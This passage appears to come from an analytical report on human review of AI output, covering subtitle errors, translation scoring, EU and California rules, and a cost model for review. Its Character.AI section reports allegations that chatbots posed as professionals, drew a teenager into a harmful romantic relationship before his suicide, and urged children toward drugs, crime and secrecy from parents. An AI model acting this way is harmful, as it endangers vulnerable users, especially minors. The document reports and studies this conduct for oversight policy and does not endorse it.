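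Prime Video also began testing AI-made video recaps in November 2025. According to Thurrott, the recap of the first season of *Fallout*, a series set after a nuclear war, wrongly placed flashbacks from 2077 in the 1950s and misdescribed a choice one main character offers another in the final episode. The show's future looks like the 1950s, which probably misled the model. *Prime Video Pulls AI Show Recaps After Fans Spot Fallout Errors* (Alston, 2025) reports that viewers noticed the errors and that Amazon had withdrawn the recaps by 12 December. The second season was due five days later. Almost any fan would have caught the errors before release, though a reviewer who had never seen *Fallout* could easily have missed them.

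In all three cases the audience reviewed the output, and the main damage was to the companies' reputations and to the voice actors and translators whose work the AI imitated. But an audience finds only the errors it can recognise. A German viewer who speaks no Japanese will notice "ChatGPT said" in a subtitle but not a fluent sentence that reverses what the character meant. These incidents are therefore weak evidence of how many errors remain in AI subtitles that nobody has complained about.

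### Netflix's rules for production partners

Netflix tries to decide how much scrutiny a use of AI needs before anyone makes the material. Its guidance applies to production partners and their vendors, according to TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*. Partners consider five principles, which Willison (2025) quotes. In short, the output doesn't copy material others own, the tool doesn't keep or train on production data, the tool runs in a secure environment where possible, the generated material is temporary and won't appear in the finished programme, and AI doesn't replace performances or union work without consent.

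A partner who answers "no" or "unsure" to any of these must ask Netflix, which may require written approval. ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use* and Broadcast describe how this works for particular uses:

| Use of AI | What Netflix requires |
|---|---|
| Coming up with ideas | Generally acceptable within the guidelines |
| Material that appears in the finished programme | Written approval in advance |
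| Main characters, or settings central to the story | Approval |
| Digital performers, or a real performer's voice or likeness | Explicit, documented consent |
| Changes to a performance's emotional tone, including lip-syncing to new audio | Caution, and written approval if the change alters the performance |
| Scenes that viewers could mistake for real events | Partners should avoid them |
| Letting a model train on Netflix's material | Forbidden |

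The most sensible part is that being unsure counts as a reason to ask. The sorting also depends on how the material will be used, so the same generated picture can be harmless as a sketch for the director but need approval as a shot in the film.

However, the rules mostly protect copyright, data and performers, and approving a use doesn't make its output correct. Netflix could approve an AI recap that puts a scene in the wrong century. The rules also depend on partners being honest. Subtitles are part of what viewers receive, so a vendor would presumably have to ask before generating them with AI. But Crunchyroll's vendor was already breaking a clear agreement, and another form might not have changed that. A streaming service therefore still needs someone to check the finished work.

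### How translators score errors

Professional translators often check a translation with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a system that grew out of European research projects. The rater highlights each error and records its type, such as accuracy, fluency or style, and its severity. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, proposed the weights that many researchers now use:

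| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Major: a real error of translation or grammar | 5 |
| Minor: a smaller imperfection | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral: a matter of the rater's taste | 0 |
| "Non-translation": a passage too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |

A perfect passage scores 0. Each major error adds 5 points, and raters mark at most five errors in a passage, so the worst score is 25. The team tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it separated good systems from bad ones while keeping the ranking stable.

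Anime Corner's *Crunchyroll's Spring 2025 Necronomico Anime Confirms ChatGPT AI Subtitles in Surprising Error* gives the German line in full: "ChatGPT said:Wenn ich die Welt von hier an weiter genießen kann,". The German part means roughly "If I can go on enjoying the world from here". If it matches the Japanese dialogue, a rater might score the line like this:

| Error | Type and severity | Points |
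|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT said" doesn't belong in the dialogue | Accuracy, major | 5 |
| "von hier an" ("from here on") sounds slightly odd for "from now on" | Style, minor | 1 |
| There is no space after the colon | Punctuation, minor | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | **6.1** |

Deleting the first two words and the colon brings the score down to 1. That fix was quick, but viewers had also reported many other translation errors in the episode, and correcting each of those would require someone who understood the Japanese.

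The points measure how badly an error damages the translation, not how much harm it could do. If a translator changed "take one tablet" to "take two tablets" in a leaflet for the dizzy patient, that would count as one major error, worth 5 points, and the leaflet would score better than the subtitle. Many versions of MQM have a higher "critical" level for errors like this. Freitag and colleagues left it out because what counts as critical often depends on the context. That is reasonable for comparing translation systems on news articles, but a hospital using the same weights would need to add the critical level back.

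MQM would also have been little help with the *Banana Fish* dub, whose worst fault was its lifeless delivery. Listeners can judge delivery without training.

### Crowds and professionals

Freitag and colleagues used MQM to test whether cheaper reviewers reach the same conclusions as professionals. They took translations from a 2020 research competition, including some by people, and had professional translators mark the errors. They also had separate groups of crowd workers and professionals rate the translations from 0 to 6. Here are some of the resulting ranks for Chinese to English, where 1 is best:

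| Translation | Competition's crowd ratings | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | Not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 (last) | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| DiDi NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The professionals ranked both human translations highest with both methods, while the crowd ranked one of them below several machine translations. The middle two columns are the most useful comparison because both groups used the same scale. They suggest that the reviewers' expertise mattered more than the method, at least for ranking whole systems. On individual passages, the two professional methods agreed only moderately.

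The crowd's ranking on the 0–6 scale is partly noise. All ten translations scored between 4.83 and 5.11, and each passage got one crowd rating compared with three from professionals. The competition's raters compared each translation with a human one instead of with the Chinese original, so a correct translation that used different words could lose points. Freitag and colleagues also think that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. When linguists reworded a German translation as freely as possible, the crowd ranked it fifth, while the professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation.

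The machines have improved greatly since then, and their remaining errors take longer to find. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had new reviewers check English-to-Russian translations from a 2024 competition, with these results per passage:

| Reviewers | Median time | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The competition's raters | 34 seconds | 0.22 | 0.43 |
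| Native Russian speakers with advanced English | 2.5 minutes | 1.68 | 1.66 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 1.74 | 2.59 |

The first two groups used almost the same method, but the second marked five times as many errors. The second group had stricter language requirements and more time per passage, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. There was also no answer key, so some of the extra marks may be matters of taste.

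The last two rows show similar numbers of major errors, which suggests that a careful bilingual reviewer may find most of the serious errors and that a professional translator mainly catches additional smaller ones. That is encouraging for a streaming service, but the professionals used a finer severity scale and the two groups may have marked different errors, so a service should test this on its own subtitles.

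The experts' marks also changed the ranking. Dubformer, a system from an AI dubbing company, made fewer and milder errors than the human translation, but the human translation scored slightly higher on the experts' combined rating for accuracy and fluency. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may now be more accurate than people but less fluent. In a drama, fluency could easily matter more than accuracy.

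Careful reviewers still disagree a lot. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, found that when two people marked errors in the same translations, at best about half of the marked passages overlapped. People agreed less on minor errors than on major ones, and language models matched people especially poorly on the minor ones. As translation improves, minor errors make up more of the difference between systems, so the best systems are becoming harder for both people and models to rank.

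Review might improve if people corrected error marks that a model or another person had already made, as in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025). Almaghout and colleagues cite research in which this uncovered missed errors and reduced the time needed by up to 12%. But reviewers could come to rely on the existing marks, as physicians do on AI advice.

Another approach is to write down what could go wrong in a particular sentence. The *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 inputs that leading systems translate badly, with rules for checking each one. For example, the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" makes clear that the nurses are men, but several leading systems used a Czech word for female nurses. A language model that makes this mistake may also miss it when judging translations, unless it is given a rule to check the nurses'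 gender. A studio could write similar rules for a whole series, covering each character's gender, name and way of speaking, and have a model apply them to every episode. As with physicians' rubrics, the check would miss whatever the rules left out.

### A chatbot sold as entertainment

Character.AI lets users chat with AI characters, including celebrities, cartoon figures and invented therapists. The company calls itself an "entertainment platform" in a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a filing in which US states said the service had more than 20 million monthly users. The states claim that the company marketed the service as harmless entertainment while knowing that its chatbots posed serious risks.

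The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Dupré reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) that Setzer had become romantically and sexually involved with one of the characters, and that this was closely linked to a breakdown before his death. Other families claimed that the service had contributed to suicides and mental health crises among young people.

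The states' allegations are broader. Forty attorneys general joined a filing in October 2026. Their concerns, summarised in *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026), include chatbots that posed as licensed professionals, exposed young users to sexualised and violent conduct, and encouraged children to use illegal drugs, commit crimes and hide content from their parents.

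Character.AI initially argued in the Garcia case that the right to free speech protected its chatbots' messages, but in May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead. In October 2025 the company announced that it would introduce age checks and end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, limiting them to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making stories and videos with characters.

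In January 2026, Character.AI, its two founders and Google, a co-defendant that had rehired the founders, agreed to settle the Garcia case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The Florida court dismissed the Garcia case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Because the parties settled, no trial determined whether the chatbots caused the deaths. The lawsuits also can't show how common serious harm is among millions of users. But a company doesn't need proof of causation to treat a child's death as a possible outcome when deciding how carefully to supervise a product.

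The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators. On 2 December it announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a newly formed company backed by a New York investment firm, had won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. Disney won a licence to some of the platform's intellectual property, and certain legal claims, for $20 million. Character.ai's chief executive, Colin Adams, said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that users' safety had "remained a priority" and that the new owner was committed to the same standards.

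The sale of Character.AI still needs a judge's approval, and a hearing is planned for 7 and 8 December (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*). Dupré reports that 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale over the privacy of children's data. The attorneys general say the data include chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors.

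### Why nobody can approve each message

A studio can check a subtitle file once before millions of people see it, but a chatbot writes each new message for one person, who expects it within seconds. If 2 million of Character.AI's users were active on a given day and each received 50 replies, there would be 100 million replies to review. Even at ten seconds each, this would take about 278,000 hours, or roughly 35,000 people working eight hours without a break. Users would also have to accept a stranger reading their private conversations before every reply.

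Even then, many reviewers would approve messages they should reject. An affectionate reply looks harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know that the user is 14, has become isolated and has been talking to the same character every night for months. To learn this, the reviewer would need to read the conversation, which takes far more than ten seconds.

Companies can instead use automatic filters that read each message, or preferably the whole conversation, and block a reply or show a crisis line. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100 million replies are dangerous, and that a filter catches 95% of them but also flags 0.1% of the safe ones:

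dangerous replies caught: 10,000 × 95% = 9,500

dangerous replies missed: 10,000 × 5% = 500

safe replies flagged: 99,990,000 × 0.1% ≈ 100,000

People could then read the flagged conversations. At two minutes each, this would take about 460 full-time reviewers, which is expensive but possible. But more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms, so reviewers might stop expecting to find anything. The 500 missed replies would still reach users every day. To estimate the number of missed replies, the company would also have to review a random sample of unflagged conversations, as Utah needs a random sample of prescription renewals.

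Much of the useful human work happens before a conversation starts. Psychologists can pose as a distressed teenager and test how each type of character responds over hundreds of messages. Staff can remove characters that claim to be doctors. The company can also restrict who uses the product, as Character.AI did with its age limit. An age limit reduces the risk to children without anyone judging individual messages, but it only works if the age checks do, and it doesn't protect vulnerable adults.

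### Stakes within one industry

A law that gives creative works lighter duties could treat a film and a chatbot featuring the same cartoon character alike, because both are entertainment. The film has a fixed script, and if its subtitles contain a mistake, the studio will probably only have to correct it. But the chatbot might answer a child who is thinking about suicide, and correcting a bad reply later can't undo any harm it caused.

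The potential harm can vary even within a streaming service. A wrong date in a recap of *Fallout* is embarrassing, but a wrong dose in the subtitles of a health documentary could injure someone who follows the advice. A company should set the amount of review for each use, based on who will receive the output, what they might do with it and whether anyone could remedy the harm. If the dizzy patient asks a "doctor" character on an entertainment app about the new tablet, a wrong answer is just as dangerous as one from a clinic.

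## Laws that tie human review to risk

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems, and it sorts systems mainly by their intended use, not by industry. *Essential Services*, a page of examples from the European Commission, lists as high-risk a chatbot that judges how urgently people contacting a mental health crisis service need help. A chatbot that plays a cartoon character usually isn't high-risk, although a suicidal teenager might talk to either. Under California's AB 3030, when a clinic's AI writes a clinical message to a patient, either a licensed provider must review the message or the clinic must tell the patient that AI wrote it.

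### How the EU decides that a use is high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies to AI that is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. Many medical devices are in this group. The second applies to uses named in Annex III of the Act. INNOQ's *Annex III* lists its eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

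The Act has no general rule that medical advice is high-risk. A tool that drafts the reply to the dizzy patient would be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment, but many drafting tools may not count as one.

An Annex III system can also be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. This exception never applies to systems that profile people. In the Commission's examples, a tool that answers an official's legal questions about a particular benefits claim is high-risk because it influences the decision. A tool that summarises medical reports for the same official is exempt, partly because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

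That exemption is safe only if the official reads the reports carefully, but summaries are meant to save people from reading them. Omissions caused most of the major errors that doctors found in AI-drafted medical notes. If an official relies on a summary that leaves out a diagnosis, a sick person could lose benefits because of a tool that was exempt from the high-risk rules. The line between exempt and high-risk tools may still change. The Commission published draft guidelines on the classification in May 2026 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

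### What Article 14 requires

Companies that supply high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The amount of oversight has to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
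- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

The list's requirement on awareness of automation bias is easy to meet. A supplier could satisfy it by putting a warning on the screen, even if the warning didn't help anyone catch more errors. In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice still misled physicians who had received AI training.

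The word "effectively" could support a stricter reading, which would require suppliers to show that reviewers catch errors. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that effective oversight is hard to define and even harder to test for. Inspectors will probably find it easier to check whether reviewers have taken a training course and whether the system has a stop button.

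Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The reason given in a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the Act), quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is the serious consequences of a wrong match.

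Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. But some strangers look so alike that they would fool anyone. If a fifth of the false matches are of this kind and each checker confirms 12.5% of the rest, each still confirms 30% overall, but together they let through:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.125 ≈ 21%

The second checker still helps, though much less than the simple multiplication suggests. The rule also uses the second opinion more cautiously than Doctronic did in Utah, because the second checker can block a match but can't approve one that the first rejected. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate, and a wrong match by the police can be especially harmful.

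### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Duty | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Supporting AI literacy among staff | In force since February 2025, with looser wording since July 2026 |
| Telling people that they are talking to AI; labelling deepfakes and certain published texts | In force since 2 August 2026 |
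| Putting machine-readable marks on AI output | In force since 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Article 14 oversight for Annex III uses | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 oversight for AI in regulated products | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

If a supplier sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, the high-risk rules won't apply to the system until its design changes significantly, and the supplier may keep selling identical units. A private hospital could therefore buy a diagnostic system in 2030 that has never had to meet Article 14. Even older systems must comply by August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities. The exemption may matter less for products built on language models, because their suppliers change them so often.

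For regulated products, the Commission may limit the Article 14 duties where other EU product law protects people at least as well. It has until August 2027 to specify these cases.

### When published text needs a label

The labelling rules in Article 50 are already in force. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about a matter of public interest, such as health or politics, must label it. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it.

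For this review, guidelines from the European Commission (2026) require reviewers to know the subject, examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. A spelling check, an automated review or "cursory editorial approval" isn't enough. If the organisation uses AI to change the substance after the sign-off, it loses the exemption. The organisation must also publish the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, or of the relevant post.

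Organisations can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories promise to have a policy for human review before publication, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Under the guidelines, though, having a policy isn't enough to earn the exemption. Breaking the Article 50 rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

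The text rule covers only what an organisation publishes. A clinic that posts an AI-written article about the tablet's side effects on its website must either label it or review it properly. If the clinic emails an AI-written reply to the dizzy patient, this rule requires neither, because private correspondence doesn't count as publication. The article may reach more people, but the reply is more likely to change what the patient does because it addresses their own symptoms.

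The disclosure duty is lighter for films and other evidently creative works. A studio that uses a digital replica of a dead actor must disclose the deepfake, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the film. The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly, and the ordinary labelling rule applies to works that both inform and entertain. The lighter duty affects only how deepfakes are disclosed, so users of a character chatbot must still be told that it is AI. Neither duty requires anyone to check the chatbot's replies to children.

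### California's choice between review and notice

California's AB 3030 has been in effect since 1 January 2025, according to BCLP's *California Turns to the Use of AI in Healthcare*. When a health facility, clinic or physician's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health, the message must disclose this and explain how to reach a person. According to Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024), the disclosure must appear at the top of an email, throughout a chat, and at the start and end of a voice message.

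Under *California AB 3030* (2024), a clinic can leave out the required notice if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The exemption sets no minimum for that review comparable to the EU's fact-checking requirement. Review is also optional, so a clinic that sends an unchecked reply with a wrong dose complies with AB 3030 as long as it includes the notice, though the patient could still sue over the dose.

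The California law uses a message's topic to measure the stakes. It does not cover appointment and billing messages, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024). That exemption is sensible for most of these messages, but not for one that wrongly postpones an urgent scan by two months.

AB 3030 sets no penalties of its own. Violations can lead to the usual disciplinary proceedings, which the state's medical boards handle for physicians, according to Duane Morris' *California Passes Novel Law Governing Generative AI Healthcare*.

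### Advice that a clinician can check

In US medical device law, the possibility of human review can be enough. Congress has excluded some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026. Its current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and replaced one issued on 6 January.

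According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that suppliers of clinical software disclose its purpose, the patients it suits, the information it needs, and how they developed and validated it. These disclosures help a clinician decide whether to use the software for a given patient, but not whether a specific answer is right. If the software gives a new tablet as the cause of a patient's dizziness, a link to the relevant passage in the drug's official information would be more useful for checking that answer.

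Software for time-critical decisions may fail the condition, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), although the FDA hasn't made clear which decisions are time-critical. This limit makes sense because a physician with 30 seconds to act can't check much, so regulating the software is safer than relying on the physician.

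The exclusion doesn't cover advice that goes straight to patients. The guidance doesn't specifically mention artificial intelligence, so it leaves many questions about AI products in general unanswered. The FDA's commissioner nevertheless presented it as a way to promote AI innovation (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*).

### Does required oversight make weak systems look safe?

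The consequences of review differ a lot between these rules:

| Rule | What has to be true | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 14 | People can understand, override and stop the system | The supplier meets one of several duties for high-risk AI |
| EU Article 50, published text | A knowledgeable person has checked the substance, and someone takes editorial responsibility | No label |
| AB 3030 | A licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message | No notice |
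| FDA guidance | A clinician could check the basis for the advice, and the software meets the other conditions | No regulation as a medical device |

In the last three, human review, or just the possibility of it, removes another safeguard. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, warned about this kind of trade-off in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what such policies expect, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. The promise of oversight then makes a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt. When the system fails, the employee who approved the output can be blamed instead of the agency that chose the system or the company that built it.

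Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show under Green's proposal that the algorithm suits the task and that people can oversee it as planned, and then submit this evidence to public review.

His argument applies only partly to Article 14, because suppliers of high-risk systems must also meet separate requirements for accuracy and risk management. It applies much better to the summarising tool, which is exempt from those requirements partly because an official is expected to review its output.

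The successful review of dictated medical notes suggests that the claim that people can't oversee AI is too broad. Green's proposal is consistent with this evidence, since it would require agencies to show that their own reviewers can do as well.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that a named reviewer prevents everyone from blaming the software. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge could penalise the lawyers because they were responsible for what they filed, whatever ChatGPT had produced. Article 50 similarly requires someone to accept legal responsibility for a published text.

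This reply works when the responsible person has real control. A publisher can drop a bad tool or give its editors more time. A nurse who has to approve 150 drafts a day can do neither, and disciplining the nurse after a mistake wouldn't make the next day's drafts safer. Article 50 handles this fairly well, because the publishing company can hold editorial responsibility. A health law could likewise hold the clinic responsible for the workload and the choice of software, and the individual provider responsible for careless reading.

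### The price of a quick signature

Suppose a clinic in California sends 1,000 AI-written replies, 20 of them with a dangerous error, and the notice leads a tenth of the affected patients to call and discover the mistake. A provider who reads the drafts might catch a third of the errors, about the share that physicians caught in the experiment by Biro and colleagues. A provider who barely looks at them might catch one in twenty.

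| What the clinic does | Dangerous errors left | Does the patient see a notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the replies unreviewed | 18 | Yes |
| Has a provider read them | About 13 | No |
| Has a provider click "approve" | 19 | No |

The exemption helps patients only if reviewers catch more errors than patients would after seeing the notice. Reviewers who read the text normally probably do, since most patients lack the knowledge to question a wrong dose. But reviewers may not if they just click quickly to approve it, and patients also lose the warning.

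It is uncertain how much the exemption encourages providers to approve drafts quickly. In the Duke survey, patients were only slightly less satisfied when told that a computer had written the reply, so a clinic loses little by including the notice. Fear of a malpractice claim gives providers a stronger reason to read carefully. But a busy provider who expects the draft to be fine may not think about the notice or a malpractice claim.

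Requiring the notice in every case would give California clinics one less reason to review drafts, so a better rule would keep the exemption but require proof of review. At 240 words a minute, a 200-word reply takes 50 seconds to read, so an approval after five seconds shouldn't count. A provider can also spend a minute on a draft and still miss a wrong dose, so the clinic could occasionally plant known errors among the drafts. It would stop any missed errors before they reached a patient, and would lose the exemption if its reviewers missed too many.

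## Calculating how much review an output deserves

The AI Act and AB 3030 affect whether a person reviews an output, but neither sets how much time or how many reviewers it deserves. Existing practice is a poor guide, because the amount of review doesn't rise steadily with the cost of an error:

| Case | Who reviews | When | How much | Cost of an error | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
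| Training InstructGPT | About 40 contractors | Before release | Answers to about 33,000 prompts | Small per ranking, but the model learns from all of them | Easy for tone, hard for specialist facts |
| Arena | Visitors | Before and after release | One vote per comparison | Low per vote | Easy for style, hard for facts |
| HealthBench | Physicians write criteria, GPT-4.1 applies them | Before release | 5,000 test conversations | A weak model may reach many patients | Easier once the criteria exist |
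| Court briefs | Lawyers | Before filing | Every citation | Fines, sometimes a lost case | Minutes to look up a decision, longer to read it |
| AI-drafted replies to patients | Clinicians | Before sending | Every draft they use | From a phone call to a death | Hard, especially for omissions |
| Utah's AI renewals | Physicians | Before the pharmacy gets them, later afterwards | All, eventually 5–10% | Low for vitamin D, high for blood thinners | Hard without test results |
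| Anime subtitles | Often viewers | Often after release | No fixed amount | Usually small and quick to fix | Easy for garbled lines, harder for meaning |
| Character chatbots | Nobody can approve each reply | Before launch, or after a filter flags a chat | A small share of chats | Possibly a child's death | Hard from a single message |

Errors that could injure someone are often also hard to spot, so an hour of review may prevent less harm than you would expect from the stakes alone. Any calculation therefore needs to include both the stakes and the share of errors that reviewers catch.

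### When review is worth its cost

Four quantities matter for each output:

- p, the chance that it contains a serious error;
- d, the reviewer's catch rate;
- C, the average cost of a serious error that gets through;
- r, the cost of the review.

Without review, the expected harm is p × C. With review, missed errors still cause p × (1 − d) × C of harm, and the review costs r. Review is worth paying for if the total is lower:

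p × (1 − d) × C + r < p × C, which simplifies to p × d × C > r

This assumes that catching an error prevents all its harm and that reviewers never spoil a good output. If they sometimes do, r should include that damage.

The figures below are illustrative except 15.8%, the share of invented content that junior clinicians detected in the *npj Digital Medicine* study.

| | Medical message | Subtitle line |
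|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious error (p) | 1% | 2% |
| Catch rate (d) | 15.8% | 90% |
| Cost of an error (C) | $50,000 | $0.50 |
| Cost of review (r) | $10 | $0.20 |
| Expected harm without review | $500 | 1 cent |
| Harm that review prevents | $79 | 0.9 cents |
| Harm that remains | $421 | 0.1 cents |

Spending $10 to review the medical message is worthwhile because it prevents $79 of expected harm, but this review is not enough, since $421 of expected harm remains.

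Reviewing every subtitle line would cost about 22 times what it saves. Sampling makes more sense, mainly because it can reveal that a whole file is bad. Suppose one file in 100 has errors in half its lines, and releasing such a file would cost the streaming service $5,000 in lost goodwill. Having a reviewer read 20 lines of each file would cost $4 per file and almost certainly catch the bad ones, saving about $50 per file on average.

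In practice, p is hard to estimate. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial note-taking products on 142 consultations and found a verified failure in between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes, depending on the standard they applied. For the cost rule, p should include only errors serious enough to cost about C. In a hospital trial that epocrates describes, physicians gave detailed safety feedback on 100 AI discharge summaries and rated one as likely to cause moderate harm and none as likely to cause severe harm. That fits the illustrative 1%, but with only one such case, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%.

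Clinicians also choose which drafts to use. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) reports an average of 0.69 errors per draft across all drafts, but 0.27 in the drafts that clinicians used. A larger share of the errors in the used drafts were subtle, such as a missing instruction about when to seek urgent care. A clinic that counts errors in all drafts will therefore overestimate p for the drafts it sends, and may also overestimate d if its test errors are too obvious.

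With the other figures unchanged, reviewing the medical message is worthwhile if more than about one such message in 790 contains a serious error, so a rough estimate of p is enough to decide.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a second clinician reads the message without knowing the first one's verdict. If the two miss errors independently, then:

combined catch rate = 1 − (1 − 0.158)² ≈ 29%

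The second review prevents another $67 of expected harm for $10, so it is worth buying too. By the same arithmetic, the clinic should keep adding reviewers until it has 13, who together would catch 89% of errors. The arithmetic gives this absurd result because it assumes that one reviewer missing an error makes the next no more likely to miss it.

Suppose instead that 80% of the errors are unrecognisable to all the clinicians, and that each clinician catches 79% of the rest. Each still catches 15.8% overall, but two together catch only 19%. The second review now prevents $17 in losses and a third would prevent about $3.50, so the clinic should stop at two. Hiring more reviewers like these would never raise the share of errors caught above 20%.

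A model might be a better second reviewer if it fails on different cases from the first reviewer. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, argue that hospitals should measure how much their failures overlap before adopting a model. They cite a 1986 software experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

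In a worked example, a hospital has clinicians and a model diagnose the same 1,000 cases separately. The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. Both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, compared with 0.71% if their errors were independent. The clinicians therefore share a fifth of the model's errors (1.5/7.5). Even if they never deferred to the model, they could catch at most 80% of its errors, compared with about 90% if the errors were independent.

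Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the overlap is more than, for example, 1.2 times what independence predicts. Showing that a model is below this limit takes many cases. With the error rates in the example, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts determine the right answer in 20,000 cases, so most would need to pool their data or accept weaker evidence.

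Very different kinds of checks are more likely to complement each other. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports a test using faults planted in AI agents' clinical work. A program with fixed rules caught 71% of the faults, a majority vote of LLM judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. If their misses were independent, the two would together catch 96%. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), fixed checks found all 27 planted defects, while an LLM reviewer with a single general prompt found 11. The fixed checks would probably do worse on faults that nobody had foreseen.

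### Rare errors and tired reviewers

Suppose a better model reduces p for the medical message from 1% to 0.1%. Reviewing each message would then cost $10 and prevent only $7.90 of expected harm, so under the rule the clinic should stop reviewing every message. But without review, 1,000 serious errors would reach patients over a million messages. Reviewing them all would catch 158 of those errors, at a cost of about $63,000 each.

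Whether that is too expensive depends on C, which is partly a value judgement. A clinic that puts the average harm at $100,000 would continue the review, and one that puts it at $50,000 would stop. A clinic should therefore publish its value for C, so that patients and regulators can challenge it. Translators' severity points can't replace C because they don't measure harm.

The catch rate may also fall as errors become rarer. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals, users reported verifying about 70% of AI-drafted content on average. If errors were equally common in the parts they skipped, a catch rate of 15.8% under full attention would drop to 11%, and the first review would prevent $55 instead of $79. The drop may be smaller, because experienced users may focus on the passages most likely to be wrong. Fatigue is another risk. In a survey of 6,695 physicians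 cited by Amoei and colleagues, burnout and fatigue were each associated with self-reported major errors.

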